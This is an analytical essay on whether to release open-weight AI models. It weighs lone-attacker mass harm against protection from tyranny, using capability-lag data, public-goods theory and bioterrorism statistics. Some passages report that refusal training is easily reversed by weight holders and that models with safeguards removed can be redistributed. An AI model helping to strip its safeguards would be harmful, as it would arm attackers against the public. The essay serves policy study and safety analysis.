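# Open-weight AI: harm that one person can cause and protection from tyranny that takes many

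## What open-weight release is and what the dispute is about

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. When training ends, they hold everything the model has learned, including its command of language, its knowledge, and its ability to reason. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

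An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay private. It runs only on its provider's systems, and users reach it through an app or programming interface that the provider controls. These definitions roughly follow *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many developers also call their open-weight models "open source", but the usual definition of that term calls for releasing the recipe for the training data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included it.

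"Open" also doesn't mean that everybody can run the model at home. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. The largest have nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, they need about three terabytes of fast memory to run, which a rack of rented servers can provide but a laptop cannot.

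A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the company that made it. Users can adapt the model to their own work, they pay only for computing, and no provider can change or retire the version they rely on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

If a provider discovers that its closed model is dangerous, it can withdraw the model for everyone. The publisher of an open-weight model can delete the file from its own page, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and pass them on. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). This is an official figure in a state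 newspaper, and it presumably includes many automatic and repeated downloads, but even a small fraction of it would be far too many copies to track down.

Nobody can monitor the copies that run on private machines either, because they send nothing to anyone. The provider of a closed model sees every request, can run software that flags suspicious ones, and can ban the accounts behind them. A good deal of the traffic to open-weight models does pass through cloud companies, which could in principle watch it, but users don't have to go through those companies, and a person with something to hide has good reason not to.

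Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, but this training works by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone with that access. In its tests of recent open models, the safeguards were almost no obstacle.

So a developer has to take any precautions against misuse before release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, tried this in October 2026 with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi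 K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material lowered the score by much less than the model's general improvement had raised it.

### Two dangers

People who argue about open weights mostly have one of two dangers in mind.

One concern is mass harm by a lone attacker, meaning a person or very small group that tries to hurt a great many people without a state's resources. The usual examples are deliberately releasing a virus and attacking computer systems that whole populations depend on. People worry that would-be attackers have mainly lacked skill, and that a capable model supplies it.

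The other is tyranny by whoever controls the strongest AI, whether a government, a company, or a few people inside either one. Rulers have always needed many people to do their surveillance, policing, fighting and paperwork, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did this work instead, that check would be gone. Defenders of open weights hope that publishing them would restore some of the check, because people outside the ruling group would then have capable AI of their own.

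The question is hard because the same properties matter to both dangers. A model that nobody can recall, monitor or restrict is an excellent tool for a poisoner. It is also the only kind of model a dissident could count on, since a government can order a provider to cut off an account or hand over its records. Any power to stop the poisoner could also be used against the dissident.

### The leading open models and how far behind they are

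Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The most often mentioned are Moonshot's Kimi series, Z.ai's GLM, the DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen. Kimi K3.1 Pro has led the field since Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). France has Mistral Large 4, and the United States has Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Amazon's Ergo. Ergo came out on 1 December and is the strongest American open-weight model.

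The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It can be measured in several ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the figure had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared. Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date. Mozilla's report, which uses different data, gives an average lag of about four months.

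Raschka's figures show no steady trend in the gap between open-weight and closed models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The lag has ranged from roughly two to six months. The figures cover only closed models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

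The gap between open and closed models also varies a lot by task, so a single number can't fully describe it. Amazon (2026) published a comparison of the two when it released Ergo, an open model. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable 70.2. On Amazon's internal set of very long tasks, Ergo was the best open model with 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable. An open model can therefore match the frontier on everyday programming and be far behind on sustained or scientific work, which is probably closer to what a would-be mass attacker needs.

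AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, and this is the estimate that people in the policy debate quote most. AISI compared the models in two ways. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, graded from beginner to expert. It also put them in simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model in this area, performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

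AISI cautions that the network tests are few and that the networks have no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. More important, two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them. A test later in July showed that open models were improving quickly but were still well behind the newest closed ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

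AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. When only closed models have a dangerous skill, defenders with access to them can find and fix weaknesses before an open model acquires the same skill. The lag also keeps a government or company with the best closed models some months ahead of a public that has only open ones, but it is not obvious how much a few months affect the danger of tyranny.

### The exchange of July 2026

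Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. The company said K3 rivalled the best American models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, describes rattled investors and policymakers in Washington who raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

On 24 July Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft, which hosts a copy.

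Much of the letter is about economics. Its signatories want cheaper access for start-ups and universities, more competition, and customers who are not tied to one supplier. They grant that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, so the basic facts about release are not in dispute. On safety, they argue that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than one company can. They also argue that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because outsiders can still break into it or misuse it, and it can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. In their view, relying on a few closed models for the most advanced AI would create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

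This worry about concentration is a rather commercial one. The letter does not use the word "tyranny" or describe any scenario in which a government or a company uses AI to hold on to power.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied three days later. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A rule against American businesses using Chinese models, he argued, would not reach people planning an attack, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for mandatory pre-release safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against companies that train their models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale. The testing would have to be worldwide to work, so China would have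 to take part. Amodei thinks this is possible, at least for biological weapons.

The sharpest disagreement is over defence. The signatories hold that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers gain more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while a defence takes years even when everything goes well, as the American vaccine programme of 2020 showed. Amodei does not claim to know that attackers gain more, and wants to settle the question with tests rather than assumptions in either direction.

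The reply discusses tyranny more than the letter does. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. But he considers open weights irrelevant to that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and secret police. The reply does not discuss whether open models could help the public resist such a state.

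Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when open models are more widely used, while Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect it from competition. White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of presenting a business interest as a safety concern, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they do not make them false.

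No ban followed. In August the White House was reportedly planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Not everyone who worries about safety wants fewer open models. Hedlin accepts that published weights have no "kill switch" but still wants the American government to spend tens of billions of dollars on safer open models, arguing that the world will otherwise use Chinese ones.

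A more general argument against release, the asymmetry argument, underlies the exchange. According to this argument, a single malicious person with a copy of the weights may be enough to cause mass harm as soon as they are released, whereas open models protect against tyranny only if a large number of people use them together.

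## The asymmetry argument, premise by premise

The asymmetry argument depends on how the separate actions of many people combine into one shared result. Economists study this question for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everybody whether or not they helped to pay. Economists used to assume that contributions simply add up, but in 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they can also combine in other ways.

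### How individual actions combine

Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds the sea wall along their own land. Brooks explains in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that everybody's protection equals the height of the lowest stretch, because the sea floods the whole island once it gets over that stretch. If person i builds to height gᵢ, the island's protection is G = min(g₁, …, gₙ). Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good.

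In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several programmers and administrators. He illustrates the possible rules for combining their efforts with a city under attack. In the first case, the strength of the city's wall depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the wall is uneven, the city's safety depends on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, its safety depends only on the highest one, which economists call the best-shot case.

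The argument about open weights also needs a threshold rule, under which nothing happens until enough people contribute.

| Rule | Formula | Result when four people contribute 1, 3, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = g₁ + … + gₙ | 12 |
| Weakest link | G = min(g₁, …, gₙ) | 1 |
| Best shot | G = max(g₁, …, gₙ) | 5 |
| Threshold | G = 1 if at least k people contribute enough, otherwise 0 | 1 if three people must give at least 3; 0 if all four must |

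When each person either acts or doesn't, best shot and weakest link are the two ends of the threshold rule. Best shot is the case k = 1, where one person is enough, and weakest link is the case k = n, where everyone has to act. According to the asymmetry argument, k is 1 for mass harm and very large for protection from tyranny.

People sometimes call misuse a weakest-link problem and sometimes a best-shot problem, and both are right. Let hᵢ be 1 if holder i causes mass harm and 0 if not. Mass harm happens if max(h₁, …, hₙ) = 1, so misuse is a best-shot problem for the attackers, who need only one success. Safety is 1 − max(h₁, …, hₙ), which equals min(1 − h₁, …, 1 − hₙ), so misuse is a weakest-link problem for everybody else.

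Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a contest in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker has to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, even if the defender has the advantage on each front. Sometimes the defender's best move is to surrender without fighting.

Varian finds that adding people makes a system more reliable when their efforts add up, because the most motivated person ends up doing the work and a bigger group is more likely to include someone very motivated. Adding people makes the system less reliable when the weakest link decides, because the least motivated person sets the level and a bigger group is more likely to include someone who hardly cares. If everyone were identical, adding people would not lower reliability in the weakest-link case. The danger comes from variation between people, which is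 why a tiny malicious minority could matter so much among millions of harmless users.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the rules on volunteers and found that people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander who skimps on the wall gets flooded along with the neighbours, and so has a reason to do their share. This finding does not carry over to attacks, because a lone attacker wants the harm to happen.

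Brooks objects to the island example itself, because a nervous inhabitant can build a wall around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. A wall around the whole coast takes four side lengths. If the first owner walls off their half completely, that takes three, and the second owner, who can use the wall in the middle, needs two more. Separate protection takes five side lengths instead of four, but an owner who walls off their half completely is protected even if the other builds nothing.

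Safety is a weakest-link outcome only to the extent that people can't protect themselves separately. A bank can secure its own computers whatever other banks do. Avoiding a contagious disease is much harder, and most people could not isolate themselves for long.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat unsafe development as a weakest-link problem, because it can endanger everyone wherever it happens. But they class a breakthrough in an area such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) as best shot, since one team's discovery could serve the whole world. This suggests a weakness in the asymmetry argument, because some kinds of protection may also need only one success.

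### Six premises and what would refute them

The argument runs as follows.

1. An open release reaches at least one person who wants to cause mass harm.
2. With the model's help, one such person can cause it.
3. Other holders of the model cannot reliably stop that person.
4. The release makes the difference, because the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere.
5. Open models protect against tyranny only if many people use them in a coordinated way.
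6. That coordination is unlikely.

Therefore, publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model does more harm than good.

**A malicious person gets the model.** This is the easiest premise to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the worry is highly motivated malicious actors. Those actors may not need the skill themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that one person who has removed a model's safeguards can pass the modified version on to many others.

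The premise would be false if people who want mass harm were so rare that none of them had a working copy during the years the model was useful. The hardware that the largest models need somewhat limits how many people can run them, but a determined person can rent it. The probability that at least one holder is dangerous depends on the number of holders and the share of them who are malicious.

**One person can cause mass harm.** This premise is much less certain. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median non-state bioterrorist incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up to mass killing. The premise would be wrong if individuals kept failing even with the best open model, for example because they couldn't get or handle the materials.

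Alexander also expects a warning before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times more effective. He expects AI to make it twice as effective first, so that a poisoner who would have killed one person kills two, and he thinks governments would then panic and ban open models. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might not be an attack between those two stages.

Another difficulty is that a ban would stop the next release but leave existing copies in place. His reassurance therefore works if the danger grows a little with each new model, but works badly if a single release brings a large jump.

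**Other holders cannot reliably stop the attacker.** In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg disputes this. He says that if only one person had an AI with superhuman hacking skills, that person could break into almost anything. If everybody had one, he argues, people would use it to repair their systems, which would end up safer than they are today. He adds that the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals, and so will get more out of the same models.

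David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that the law-abiding majority won't necessarily cancel out the malicious few. Cold War strategists found it hard enough to keep two nuclear powers in balance. Even if a balance came eventually, very destructive attacks might come first. Wroe also thinks it telling that Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about hacking.

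Varian's model of an attacker and a defender is one way to think about who is right. The chance that the system withstands attack depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side weighs the burden of its effort against what it stands to gain. If that burden is smaller for the defender, relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from trying again. If it is smaller for the attacker, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacks continue.

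An open model reduces the work both sides must do, so the outcome depends on whose work it reduces more. A fanatic who values success above everything else is also very hard to discourage by making the work harder.

Whether the premise holds depends largely on what "reliably" means. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 is excellent against theft, but quite possibly inadequate if the hundredth attempt kills a million people. To refute the premise for the worst harms, a critic would have to show that defences stop nearly every serious attempt or keep the damage small when one gets through.

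**The release makes the difference.** If an attacker could get the same help from an older open model or a textbook, or by tricking a closed model, withholding this release would not prevent the harm. The premise can also stop being true within months, once other developers catch up.

The effects of releasing an open model also depend on who lacks an alternative. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which a release can narrow the gap between privileged and poorly equipped actors while raising what everyone can do, including attackers. The result depends on whose abilities rise and how well each actor turns them into harm or protection. A state's hackers will usually have substitutes for an open model, but a lone attacker or a small hospital trying to defend itself may not.

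**Protection from tyranny takes many people.** Open-weight advocates have long worried about unequal access to models. Jeremy Howard wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service. That is a reason to want many people to have the full model, but it doesn't show that they must act together to prevent tyranny. A single court or newspaper with a good model might do a lot alone, in which case the premise is too strong.

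A stranger objection appears in an online discussion, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The opening post argues that if AI makes cheap and devastating weapons possible, only a strong central authority can keep them out of the wrong hands. A commenter replies that rulers have behaved better when ordinary people could hurt them. Once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, rulers had to take the masses seriously, and the commenter thinks this is basically why democracy exists.

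If the commenter is right, the asymmetry argument is in some tension with itself. It assumes that one person with an open-weight model can do enormous damage, but such a person could presumably threaten a ruler alone.

The tension is real but probably smaller than it looks. An engineered virus would kill a ruler's subjects as readily as the ruler, who is likely to have better shelter. The commenter gives no evidence that firearms led to democracy, and when armed peasants did win, they mostly fought in large numbers.

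**That coordination is unlikely.** Brooks uses a textbook game to show how people can fail to cooperate even when all of them want to. Two people can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. Each therefore gains 1 if both contribute, a lone contributor loses 1, and nothing changes if neither contributes. Both contributing and neither contributing are stable outcomes, because in each case neither person gains by changing their choice alone.

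Each person's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If p is the chance that the other person contributes, contributing is worthwhile when 2p − 1 is above zero, so when p is more than one half. If the government punishes people who act, and the loss from contributing rises from 1 to 1.8, p has to be above 0.9. A regime can therefore prevent resistance without changing anybody's opinion of it, by making people less sure of each other or more afraid.

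The same calculation shows how the premise could be wrong. Anything that lets people safely find out that others will join raises p, and if p is high enough, cooperating is the sensible choice. But the game has only two people, and in a large movement people also have a reason to stay at home and let others take the risk.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the older, broader idea that destroying is easier than protecting. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this the first of five claims in a 2008 paper. They added that science lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and that in a huge population a few people are bound to want to. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they defended these claims and named AI among the technologies that might give many people the power to destroy life on Earth. As a remedy,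 they proposed making people morally better by biological means.

In their everyday example, most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save that many. They also compare a human life to a house of cards. In Hirshleifer's terms, staying alive is a weakest-link outcome, because it depends on many conditions and removing any one of them is enough to kill.

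Harris (2010) argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that the claim is plainly false. Someone who raises the alarm about a school fire can save hundreds of children in minutes. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Harris adds that smallpox vaccination has saved lives on the same scale as the disease took them.

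Persson and Savulescu answer that they never denied such rescues. They argue that there are fewer opportunities to save lives than to kill, because a rescuer has to be there when a threat arises, while a killer can choose the time and place. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to cover every country, but spreading it again from the world's major airports would be much quicker.

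I think they are right about opportunity, but this helps the asymmetry argument less than it seems to.

 

Defenders waiting for a lone attacker are in Schuringa's position. They can prevent harm only because someone threatens it, and whether they can stop it depends on the particular attack. Harm can also be rare even when it is easy to cause. Persson and Savulescu accept that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures keep them from abusing this power.

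Arson is a good example for the asymmetry argument. One person with petrol and a match can destroy in an hour a building that took a year to put up, while putting the fire out requires a trained crew to arrive in time with a fire engine and enough water. But whether protection takes many people depends on what is being protected. Even if the building is lost, one person who sounds the alarm can get everyone out alive.

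Whistleblowing is evidence against the asymmetry, because one person can expose what a powerful institution hides. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended that collection. Secrecy is a weakest-link outcome because it lasts only as long as every insider keeps quiet, so in this case the ease of breaking things worked against the powerful. Snowden could disclose the programme alone, but ending it took journalists and a majority in Congress.

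If things are easier to destroy than to maintain, that should be true of a tyranny too, because a tyranny also needs many things to keep working. But a regime can replace an official who resigns or repair a sabotaged system, while a human body can replace or repair far less. So the claim that harming is easier does not show by itself that resistance takes many people. That depends on how easily the regime can replace what it loses.

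### Why the premises are not enough

Even if all six premises are true, it doesn't follow that release does more harm than good. Almost every country lets most adults drive, although any driver can kill several people and other drivers usually can't prevent it. No country lets private citizens keep smallpox. One malicious person is enough to cause harm in both cases, but smallpox could cause far more harm than a car, and letting people keep it would have far less benefit.

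Invented numbers illustrate the same point for AI. Suppose a release raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 1,000, which adds 1,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that coordinated resistance is very unlikely, so the release lowers the chance of a tyranny that would kill ten million people by only 1 in 5,000. That still avoids 2,000 expected deaths, so on these two counts the release does more good than harm. If the release instead raises the chance of the attack by 1 in 200, it adds 5,000 expected deaths and does more harm than good. The answer changes even though, in both cases, one person can carry out the attack and resistance takes many people.

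At this step, Persson and Savulescu concluded only that scientific progress is worse "in one respect", and said they had not settled whether its good sides outweigh its bad ones. In later work they speculated that technology became harmful on the whole once it could end all worthwhile life, and that it stays so for as long as people cannot handle it responsibly. That conclusion rests on the size of the possible loss as well as on the ease of causing it.

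People also disagree about how bad the tyranny would be. The opening post in the discussion of cheap weapons suggests that life under a few all-powerful rulers might be tolerable, because AI would let even a few slightly generous rulers keep everyone comfortable cheaply. The commenter answers that people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their generosity, and cites North Korea. The worse someone expects life under such rulers to be, the more weight they will give to the protection from open models.

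Wroe rejects the choice between the two dangers. He argues that the alternative to unrestricted release is regulation by elected and accountable governments, and that nobody is proposing to give the state unlimited access and everyone else none. If he is right, holding back a model adds less to the risk of tyranny than open-weight advocates fear, and even a small chance of a successful attack could be enough to make release the worse option.

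## The chance that at least one holder causes mass harm

Suppose N people hold an open-weight model, and each has the same chance p of causing mass harm in a given year, whatever the others do. Any one holder causes no harm with probability 1 − p. The probability that all N cause none is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that at least one causes mass harm is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

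When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np). The result then depends only on Np, the average number of attacks per year, so doubling the number of holders has the same effect as making each holder twice as likely to attack.

With a million holders, the formula gives these results:

| Each holder's chance per year | At least one attack within a year | At least one attack within ten years |
|---|---|---|
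| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody has measured p, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. To observe a rate of 1 in 100 million, a researcher would have to follow 100 million holders for a year just to expect a single attack. Someone who believes the top row should expect a disaster almost at once, while someone who believes the bottom row can reasonably call it remote.

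Sotos (2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a technological civilisation can expect to last. The journal version, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), starts from the premise that very few people have so far been able to end civilisation, but biotechnology could give thousands or millions that power. If E people have it and each has a chance P of using it in a given year, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). The median lifetime is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, the median is 70 years when 10,000 people have the power and about eight months when a million do. If P is one in a billion, it is 70,000 years with 10,000 people and 700 years with a million.

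Sotos used the number of authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as a guide to E. He concluded that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about P. He also suggested that this could be why astronomers see no other civilisations. Half of the remaining civilisations would end in each median lifetime, so about one in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 median lifetimes.

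P is as much a guess here as it is for AI, and many people who publish in biomedicine could not make a plague. The formula also treats E and P as constant, although people would surely change their laws and habits after a first narrow escape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses similar reasoning in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some invention could make devastation almost certain unless societies police people far more closely.

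### Which holders matter

Holders differ widely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts possible attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are prepared to spend. Most holders don't want to hurt anybody, whatever their abilities and resources.

If each person i independently has a chance pᵢ of attacking, the chance that at least one person attacks is 1 minus the product of all the terms 1 − pᵢ. When the individual chances are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum, and people with no chance of attacking add nothing to it.

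Suppose 200 people in the world are willing to attempt mass harm and able to carry it out with the model's help, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. If these 200 are among a million holders, the average chance per holder is 2 in 10 million. If nine million more people download the model, all of them harmless, the chance that at least one holder succeeds is still 18%, but putting the old average and the new total into the simple formula gives 86%.

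More holders add risk only if they include someone willing and able to cause mass harm who could not get the model before. A determined attacker is likely to get a useful model early, so the millions of later downloads may add very little risk. A version that runs on cheaper hardware could add more, because it reaches people who could not run the original. A more capable model could add even more. If it makes 2,000 of the willing able to cause mass harm instead of 200, the yearly chance that at least one does so rises from 18% to 86%, even if the number of downloads stays the same.

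Download counts are a poor estimate of N, because many downloads are automatic repeats and a single copy on a server can have thousands of users.

The police also catch some attackers. In September 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged a doctor and two other men over an alleged Islamic State-linked plot to poison people in public places with ricin, a toxin from castor beans (IBTimes UK, *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning*, 2026). If the authorities stop a share c of attackers, each person's chance falls to (1 − c)pᵢ. Stopping half of the 200 would lower the yearly chance from 18% to 9.5%, and stopping 95% would lower it to 1%.

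The simple formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to attack, but attackers imitate each other. If each attack inspires r further attacks on average, one original attack leads to 1/(1 − r) attacks in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. Imitation doesn't change the chance of a first attack, but it can make its consequences much worse. It also makes yearly averages misleading, because an average of 0.2 attacks a year could mean one attack every five years or four at once every twenty.

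### The record of attackers

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 cases between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 led to an attack or attempted attack, and only 28 of those were biological. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Together, all the attacks, most of them chemical, killed at least 546 people in 35 years.

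Biological attacks are rare even among terrorist attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that they made up 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019.

Most of the best-known biological attacks killed few people or none. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and 751 people fell ill but nobody died. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo but infected no one, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. That fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders.

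A second START database covers individual attackers, including ordinary criminals. It lists 12 people who each killed at least five with such weapons, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. This group, the deadliest on record, killed an average of 17 people each, far below the harm that the asymmetry argument is about.

Attacks did come in waves. Aum Shinrikyo was behind the first in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq the second in 2007, and Islamic State the third from 2014 to 2017. These waves show that attacks cluster, but they are weaker evidence that strangers will copy a lone attacker, because each was a campaign by an organisation.

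It is hard to tell from this record whether mass attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out or because those who do lack the skill. Binder finds that attackers generally have little chemical or biological skill. If lack of skill has held them back, a model that supplies it could quickly make mass attacks more common, and decades of failed attempts would be weak evidence that future ones will fail.

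Some terrorists are willing to cause mass harm. Harmouch (2026) finds that recent al-Qaeda publications still express a resolve to acquire and use weapons of mass destruction. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its analysis *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) also describes interviews in which militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Cambridge researchers that they use chatbots a lot, for example to make their explosives more powerful. Most of the AI use in these findings was for help with ordinary violence.

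In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), Peter Bergen writes that terrorists have managed only crude weapons that killed few people since the attacks of September 2001, and that American politicians exaggerated the danger. But he expects AI and synthetic biology to let terrorists, who are often well educated, create pathogens that earlier militants could not. START's data give limited support to the point about education. START could establish the schooling of only 148 of 541 individual attackers, and 54 of those 148 had done some postgraduate study. Bergen also takes the current warnings more seriously because they come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians, but this is a weak reason because those leaders have interests of their own.

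No non-state attacker has caused an epidemic in the 35 years that START covers. If the risk had been 8% a year throughout, there would still have been roughly a one in 20 chance of no such epidemic. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk in the past, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%, and most of it predates capable AI.

### Three estimates of the risk with AI

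In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to replace N with something more meaningful by dividing people into three groups: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would try in a given year and how many the authorities would stop. He then estimates that an attack would have about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

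The share of people who would try to cause mass harm is the hardest to estimate. Righetti's estimates range from about 0.3 per million a year for the biologists to 0.01 per million for the third group.

He then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. A 1% annual risk spread over 981,000 people is about 1 in 100 million each, which matches the middle row of the table for a million holders.

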